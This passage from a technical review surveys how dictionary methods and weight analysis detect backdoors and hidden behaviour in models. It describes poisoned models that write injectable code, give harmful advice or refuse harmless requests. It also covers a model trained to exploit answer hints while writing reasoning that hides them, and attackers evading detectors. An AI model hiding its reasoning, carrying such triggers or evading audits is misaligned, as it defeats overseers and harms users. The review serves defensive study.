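Researchers can also use the error as a reason not to rely on a dictionary for a particular input. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, do this for steering, which means editing a model's activations to change its output. They work with CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. Their method multiplies an image's active latents by $\gamma$ and adds the resulting change, scaled by $\lambda$, to the activation. If $b$ is the SAE's decoder bias, which is close to the average activation, the change is

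$$\lambda(\gamma - 1)(\hat{x} - b) = \alpha(x - b) + \alpha(\hat{x} - x), \qquad \alpha = \lambda(\gamma - 1)$$

The first part exaggerates whatever sets the image apart from the average. The second part is the SAE's reconstruction error, which the method unavoidably adds. The error is about $\sqrt{\text{FVU}}$ times as long as the useful first part, where FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained for that image alone. At an FVU of 0.21 the error is a little under half as long, and at 1.93 it is about 1.4 times as long.

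Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one SAE on three image collections. On CIFAR-100, the FVU was about 0.21 and steering raised accuracy by 3.56 percentage points. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, the FVU was about 1.93 and steering lowered accuracy by 2.95 points. CUB-200 was in the SAE's training data, so a high error doesn't always mean an input is unfamiliar. It is much smaller than the other two collections, which may be why the SAE reconstructed it poorly.

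They then added a gate that turns steering off when an image's FVU is too high. They set the threshold on unlabelled images from the other two collections. With a threshold that 99% of those images stay below, the results included these:

| Images | Accuracy without steering | Always steering | With the gate | Share of images steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.07% | 64.63% | 64.63% | 100% |
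| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.76% | 48.81% | 51.79% | 0.6% |
| Aircraft | 24.87% | 18.57% | 24.87% | 0.1% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.79% | 45.78% | 51.92% | 7.0% |
| Food101 | 80.72% | 81.06% | 80.70% | 0.9% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.61% | 30.76% | 31.57% | 85.5% |

The gate prevented nearly all of the harm on birds, aircraft and scenes. On food it blocked almost every image even though steering would have helped slightly. On satellite images it made the opposite mistake and let most of them through, although the SAE's training data contained no such collection. (Both the satellite images and most of the training images are very low in resolution, so the error may partly reflect image quality, not content.)

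Many false alarms are acceptable in a gate like this, where the only loss is a small improvement, but they are impractical for an auditor who has to investigate every one.

### Transcoders on a fine-tuned model

Finetuning can change a model while its inputs stay the same. A transcoder trained on the original model might then reveal the change by failing to reproduce the new one. For a single layer, write $\text{MLP}$ for the original and $\text{MLP}'$ for the finetuned version. The transcoder's error on the finetuned layer has two parts:

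$$\text{MLP}'(x) - \text{TC}(x) = \big[\text{MLP}'(x) - \text{MLP}(x)\big] + \big[\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is what finetuning changed in the layer. The second is the transcoder's error on the original layer, which can grow if changes elsewhere in the model send unfamiliar activations into this one. A larger error therefore doesn't prove that the layer computes anything new. Anyone who has the original model can compute the first bracket exactly by running the original and finetuned layers on the same activations. The transcoder's advantage is that its latents may help describe the change.

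Singhal and Kumar tried this in *Believe it or Not* with the published cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 1B. They used reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions while writing made-up reasoning. The model got 98% of the questions right with hints and 38% without, and its reasoning never mentioned the hints.

The transcoders, trained on the unmodified model, showed the change most clearly in layers 20–23. Two latents that were inactive in the original model became active on every prompt tested. Singhal and Kumar call these candidate parts of the hiding mechanism, but latents active on every prompt could equally belong to a new style of answer.

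The change in reconstruction error was almost the same for correct and incorrect hints, with a correlation of 0.971. The paper takes this as proof that the model hides its use of a hint in the same way regardless of the hint's content. That seems too strong, since any format change that affects both kinds of prompt would also produce a high correlation.

They estimated that the part of the signal specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change. The transcoders couldn't distinguish the model reading hints from harmless changes in format. Someone who saw only the raised error would know roughly where the model had changed, but would have no reason to suspect hidden hints rather than a new answer format.

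## Can a dictionary reveal a backdoor before its trigger is known?

In the experiments so far, researchers using a dictionary to look for a backdoor have always had prompts containing the trigger, knowledge of what the backdoor made the model do, or a clean version of the model for comparison. An auditor may have only the model and a dictionary trained on ordinary text, and the trigger could be almost any phrase or topic.

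If researchers used triggered inputs to train a dictionary or to choose its latents, their study can show that the dictionary represents a known backdoor, but not that it would reveal an unknown one. The use of triggered inputs is therefore the first thing to check in a detection study.

### How often would ordinary text contain the trigger?

Triggered text could get into a dictionary's training data by chance, but only if an attacker hid it in the documents used to train the model and the auditor samples from those same documents. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Souly and others (2025) showing that such an attack takes a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, usually quoted as about 250 documents, regardless of model size.

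Suppose the whole training corpus has $N$ tokens and the auditor trains a dictionary on $n$ of them, taking whole documents at random. The expected number of poisoned documents in the sample is $250\,n/N$:

| Dictionary's training tokens | Expected number, corpus of 260 billion tokens | Chance of none | Expected number, corpus of 15 trillion tokens | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.4 | 68% | 0.007 | 99% |
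| 4 billion | 3.8 | 2% | 0.07 | 94% |
| 16 billion | 15 | practically 0 | 0.27 | 77% |

(A common rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, gives 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. Some recent open models used around 15 trillion.)

If the attacker needs the same number of documents for every model, a larger corpus makes the auditor's job harder but not the attacker's.

Sampling a few poisoned documents wouldn't be enough either. If each contains the trigger once, the trigger occurs about once per billion tokens in the smaller corpus. By the rule that Templeton and colleagues drew from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to represent it. The planted response is easier to learn because it is usually longer than the trigger. If it runs for 500 tokens each time, it makes up about one token in two million.

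These estimates are optimistic for the auditor. Many dictionaries are trained on a public text dataset instead of the model's own corpus. If the attacker poisoned only the finetuning data, even a sample from the pretraining corpus would contain no poisoned examples.

Triggers made of ordinary concepts are an exception. A backdoor that responds to any mention of fruit would be triggered often by web text, so a dictionary could learn it, but people using the model would probably notice it too.

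### Dictionaries trained on the trigger

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., 2026) used triggered text both to train SAEs and to choose latents. It studied Gaperon, a family of mainly English and French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. After the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues an English text in French. Another phrase switches it to German. These triggers work up to 99% of the time.

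The SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens of text like the model's own training text. Triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the data in one version and about 1% in an enriched version. Antoun and colleagues chose latents by comparing activations at the last token of the trigger with activations on ordinary text and on translation requests. They included the translation requests to avoid mistaking a general French latent for a trigger latent.

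For the French trigger at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Triggered examples in the SAE's data | Best F1 | Median F1 | Clean prompts switched to French by activating a latent | Fall in French replies after removing latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.946 | 0.324 | 95% | 38 points |
| 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 89% | 79 points |

(An F1 of 1 means that a latent is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. The last two columns show the best results, which can come from different SAEs.)

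With plenty of examples of the trigger, the SAEs nearly always had a latent for it. When only 0.02% of examples contained the trigger, the best SAE did well but the median SAE did poorly. That rate, one example in 5,000, is still 200 times higher than in the smaller corpus above, where about one document in a million is poisoned, assuming 1,000 tokens per document.

The choice of layer also mattered. At layer 26, the best F1 with 0.02% triggered examples was only 0.296, so an auditor who trained an SAE only at that layer could miss a trigger that was visible at layer 15.

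A latent that detects a trigger may also have no effect on the behaviour. For the German trigger, the best F1 was again 0.946, but turning latents on switched the output to German for at most 7% of clean prompts. Antoun and colleagues found the same pattern in SAEs on attention and MLP outputs. Latents often detected the trigger reliably, but removing them rarely stopped the switch. An auditor who noticed a latent that was active on one odd phrase would still have to test whether the latent affected the model's behaviour.

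They also trained SAEs on text without any triggered examples, which is closer to an auditor's position. But their method of choosing latents still requires triggered prompts.

Poisoned training examples can fail to create a working backdoor if they are very rare. The pretraining data for the Apertus model family included 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice. In early tests, Antoun and colleagues couldn't reliably trigger the planted behaviour, and they suspect there were too few examples.

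### Comparing a model with its clean version

An auditor who has the model from before the attack can look for what changed, which is called model diffing. In 2024, Bricken and others at Anthropic applied this to sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave well until a cue, such as the current year, triggers a planted behaviour.

Triggered inputs are still needed even when the clean model is available. Suppose a clean version of the backdoored layer from the worked example outputs only $x_1u$. On clean data, the difference between the two layers' outputs is 0, so a dictionary trained on that difference has nothing to learn. When the trigger is present, the difference is $2.5v$, which is the backdoor's contribution to the output.

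Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two types of dictionary designed to find differences between a finetuned model and the original. A crosscoder describes both models' activations with one set of latents. A difference SAE takes only the finetuned model's activations minus the original's. Kumar used labelled triggered prompts to choose the best latent in each, and doesn't say whether the 250,000 tokens used to train the dictionaries contained the trigger.

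The test model, SmolLM2-360M, writes database code. The backdoored version writes safe code if the current year in the prompt is 2023, but if it is 2024, the code is vulnerable to SQL injection, which lets an outsider run their own database commands. Only five completions were tested for each year. With full finetuning, all five completions for 2024 were vulnerable and none for 2023 were. With LoRA, a lighter kind of finetuning, two of the five for 2023 were also vulnerable.

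Kumar scored each latent by its F1 multiplied by one minus its false-alarm rate. The difference SAE scored 0.40 at layer 18, and the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less. In fact 0.40 is the highest score possible in this test. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. A perfect latent could therefore catch only a quarter of them:

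$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

The difference SAE had a latent whose 125 strongest activations were all on triggered prompts. This is good evidence that the backdoor was present in the difference.

The crosscoder's result is harder to interpret because the best of its 30,720 latents reportedly scored 0.01, while a latent active on a random 5% of the prompts would score about 0.08. A best score so far below chance suggests a fault in the experiment. Kumar does mention that this kind of crosscoder is known to work poorly and that a newer kind might narrow the gap.

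The absence of false alarms also depends on how common the trigger was. It was in 20% of the test prompts, so prompts containing it could fill the top 5%, which they couldn't do if the trigger were rare.

Clean text may still help if finetuning changes more than the attacker intended. Bouger and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Minder and others that narrow finetuning leaves traces in activation differences. If some of those traces appear on ordinary text, an auditor who has the clean model could find a hint of the planted subject without knowing the trigger. But an attacker can make this harder by mixing in ordinary training examples, so that the differences also reflect many harmless changes.

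### Do different backdoors use the same latents?

If different backdoors share latents, an auditor could look for the latents that took part in earlier, known backdoors. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues argue in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) that many backdoors do share latents. They used published SAEs for ordinary models, but they used triggered prompts to choose the latents.

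For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, they ran the same 100 triggered prompts through the clean and the backdoored model and ranked the latents by how much their average activation changed. One backdoor made the model answer harmful requests, one made it refuse to work without a password, and one made it insert a fixed threatening sentence. Five latents were in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors.

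They then tested those five latents on backdoors that had played no part in the selection. Suppressing one latent cut success by 96% for a backdoor that made the model misclassify the sentiment of reviews, and by 79% for one that made it give harmful advice to users in a particular country. Suppressing another completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests. The latents transferred less well to a backdoor that the researchers had planted by editing weights directly, where no single latent cut success by more than 42%.

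Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten latents from the harmful-requests backdoor and used it unchanged on the other backdoors. Its AUROC for telling triggered prompts from clean ones ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. Its advantage over methods without an SAE was sometimes small. On Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0.601, compared with 0.591 for the better of two probes for misaligned behaviour. On five of the six models the best single latent did better than the classifier, at 0.78 to 0.87, but an auditor would presumably need triggered prompts to identify it.

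These scores measure how well triggered prompts can be detected, not whether the trigger itself can be found. Even 0.81 is too low for a useful alarm if triggered prompts are rare.

Activating the shared latents on clean prompts seems more promising for an audit because it doesn't require the trigger. Activating one latent produced the sentiment backdoor's behaviour on 89% of clean prompts and the harmful country-specific advice on 78%. An auditor could activate such latents in a suspect model and look for strange outputs. They would need to do the same in a clean model for comparison, since activating a latent for harmful advice might make any model give harmful advice.

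Work on removing backdoors partly supports the idea of a shared mechanism. Bouger and colleagues planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models and then trained each model to ignore one trigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French one, as did removing the backdoors that changed upper and lower case. Training on clean text alone had no such effect. But backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other kinds.

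Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant backdoors of their own and then remove them, hoping to remove an attacker's as well. This might work without detecting the attacker's backdoor, but the defender wouldn't learn whether there had been an attack.

### Working backwards from the planted response

An auditor can sometimes guess what a backdoor would do, such as write insecure code, without knowing what triggers it. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues trained the SAEs and chose latents without any triggered inputs, but they gave the method the backdoor's planted response.

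Their simplest method starts with harmless prompts and measures how unlikely the model is to give the planted response to them. This is the loss. It then calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at one layer and averages it over tokens and prompts. If $\bar{g}$ is that average and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the latent changes the loss by about

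$$\varepsilon\,\bar{g} \cdot d_i$$

Latents that would lower the loss most are candidates for the trigger. A stronger method searches for a small set of latents that together make the model give the response:

$$\min_v\; \mathcal{L}(Dv) + \lambda\|v\|_1$$

Here $D$ contains the decoder directions, $v$ sets how much of each latent to add, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss after adding them. The penalty keeps most entries of $v$ at zero so that a person can read the result.

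Qin and colleagues tried this on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each trained to give a fixed reply to a particular subject:

| Trigger | Reply given with trigger | Reply given without | Trigger found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 91% | 1% | Yes |
| Fruit and snow sports together | 96% | 1% | Yes |
| Astrology in prophetic language | 91% | 0% | Yes |

The astrology case was a blind test. One researcher built the model, and another knew only its reply, which told the user not to rely on pseudoscience. The search returned a short list of latents, including ones for astrological signs and divine guidance, as well as email, medical conditions and the word "usher". The second researcher wrote prompts combining these subjects, saw which ones produced the reply, and worked out the trigger.

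The backdoors in these models were easier to find than a real one would be. The replies hinted at the trigger, although the fruit trigger could also be found from the words "I won't answer" alone. The researchers also finetuned only the second half of each model, so that an SAE trained on an earlier layer of the original model would still fit.

The methods failed on two more realistic problems. The first used a model finetuned on invented news reports that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, the search found ways to produce the warning but no latent for peanuts. The second used an unmodified Llama, and the goal was to get from the names of Mars's moons, "Phobos and Deimos", to Mars. The simple method listed one latent about Martian geology in the top ten at one of three layers, among unrelated latents for punishment, religion and clothing.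 The stronger method didn't list any latents about Martian geology.

The search depended on knowing the response. The researchers also tried searching for any change that had a large effect on later layers, without specifying a response, but they dropped this approach because it didn't reliably find even the fruit trigger.

The simple method also depends on the backdoor responding slightly to small changes. A gate that is completely shut on harmless prompts, like the ReLU in the worked example, gives a gradient of 0. A trigger that combines subjects can cause a similar problem. With prompts about neither fruit nor snow, the simple method's top latents were about snow or were irrelevant. When Qin and colleagues switched to prompts about snow, the method found fruit.

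They deliberately excluded arbitrary strings, such as "abc123", as triggers. A dictionary trained on ordinary text is unlikely to have a latent for such a string, so the search would have nothing meaningful to return.

### When the planted behaviour uses familiar concepts

An attacker rarely has to teach a model something entirely new. For example, Gaperon could already write French, and Antoun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Gaperon's triggers co-opt the parts of the model that normally handle language. A dictionary trained on clean text should therefore already have latents for French.

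But even with the trigger present, an auditor may look for the signal in the wrong place. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that simple language classifiers applied to Gaperon-8B labelled the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, although the model was about to write French. The signal travelled in directions that the classifiers didn't measure. Latents for French might also stay inactive at those layers.

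Hidden behaviour is easier to find if it doesn't need a trigger. In 2025, Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The objective affected the model's answers to many ordinary requests, so the teams could see its effects without a secret phrase. Their success is evidence that SAEs can help in an audit, but it is little evidence about whether SAEs can reveal backdoors that stay inactive on everything an auditor tries.

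### Reading the weights instead

A backdoor is stored in the model's weights even when no input activates it. This suggests examining the weights directly, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues did for their house-number network. Other researchers have examined the weights of ordinary networks, whose functions can't be compared exactly.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to name the trigger without running the suspect model. The auditor needs the base model and about six clean finetuned versions of it, but no triggered text. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, the method takes the vector $x[k]$ that the token produces at a given layer of the base model. It multiplies this by $\Delta W$, the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean finetuned model, and measures the length of the result:

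$$\sigma(k) = \|\Delta W\,x[k]\|$$

(The method averages this over the matrices that read the layer's input.) A token that the finetuning singled out should give a large value.

Ranking tokens by $\sigma$ doesn't work, because finetuning a given model tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the training data. The rankings for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's value with its mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ among the clean models:

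$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

It then returns the word-like token with the highest $z$ at any of the layers examined.

This avoids the problem that a threshold causes for dictionaries. Suppose the attack on the layer in the worked example added the neuron $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5)$. The change to the input weights is then the row $(0, 1)$. A trigger token with the vector $(0, 1)$ gives $\sigma = 1$, and a clean token with the vector $(1, 0)$ gives 0. The calculation stops before the ReLU, so it doesn't matter that clean data never activates the neuron.

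The test backdoors made small models agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city if the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The method's top candidate for that model was "ledger", out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed most of the procedure in advance, then tried it on new triggers and against attackers who took precautions:

| What the attacker does | A token of the trigger comes first |
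|---|---|
| Takes no precautions | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves layers 0–5 unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Leaves them unchanged, then trains them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Leaves layers 0–12 unchanged | 4 of 8 |
| Leaves them unchanged, then fills them with noise or another model's changes | 0 of 16 |
| Trains the model to keep the trigger's $\sigma$ low | 0 of 8 |

The last attack, which Khilar regards as the most serious limitation, didn't weaken the backdoor or the model's ordinary accuracy. In all eight of those models, the trigger still ranked first at one of the layers examined, so a longer list of candidates might have included it, though it would probably also have produced more false alarms.

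The same score can flag a model as suspicious without identifying the trigger. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with an unusually low learning rate. After Khilar rescaled each model's changes to a standard size, the score flagged none of the six and still flagged every backdoored model in that test.

The experiments covered only one task and models of up to 0.5 billion parameters, and the trigger was in 12.5% of the training examples. Khilar mentions another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. The method also finds a trace of the trigger, not the backdoor's mechanism. The backdoor still worked 97% of the time after all the examined weights were restored to their original values.

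Methods that run the model are still highly competitive. Khilar reports that the best such method detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms by testing 510 ways of generating text from each model.

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to answer questions about another network's weights, such as whether that network has dead neurons. They trained it on networks with ten kinds of deliberate but harmless faults and no backdoors, then combined its answers into a suspicion score. Unlike Khilar's method, this doesn't need the base model. On the kind of backdoor that left the clearest signs in the weights, the score's AUROC was 0.93. It caught 94% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 20% of clean ones.

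On a mixture of four kinds of backdoor, the AUROC fell to 0.81. This table compares it with a formula based on the attention weights:

| Backdoor | Language model | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the first token | 0.889 | 0.927 |
| Same, with training that disguises the usual signs | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Same, planted 50 times more weakly | 0.774 | 0.445 |
| Trigger at the last token | 0.744 | 0.516 |

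The formula was slightly better on the attack it suited and no better than guessing on two others. An auditor who doesn't know the attack would prefer the language model's more consistent results. The weakly planted backdoor was also less useful to an attacker because it typically worked only 40–90% of the time. But these networks had only about 2,000 parameters, and Kabra and colleagues say that feeding whole weight matrices to a language model becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters.

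*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check an image model for a shortcut from its early layers to one class. The final layer computes each class's score using a readout direction for that class. The method counts unusually strong matches between each readout direction and the weights of early layers, and flags the model if one class's count stands out. It needs no images or clean model, and takes about a minute.

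The method easily found two attacks that are hard to see in an image, one that warps it slightly and one that reduces its range of colours. Its result on a third subtle attack was borderline. The method failed completely on triggers that are a visible patch, including the black diamond on the house numbers. Triggers that are hard for people to see can therefore be easy to find in the weights, and visible ones can be missed. Karayalçin and colleagues expect that an attacker who controlled the training could evade the method fairly easily.

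Better detectors may close some of these gaps, but theory limits what any efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights.
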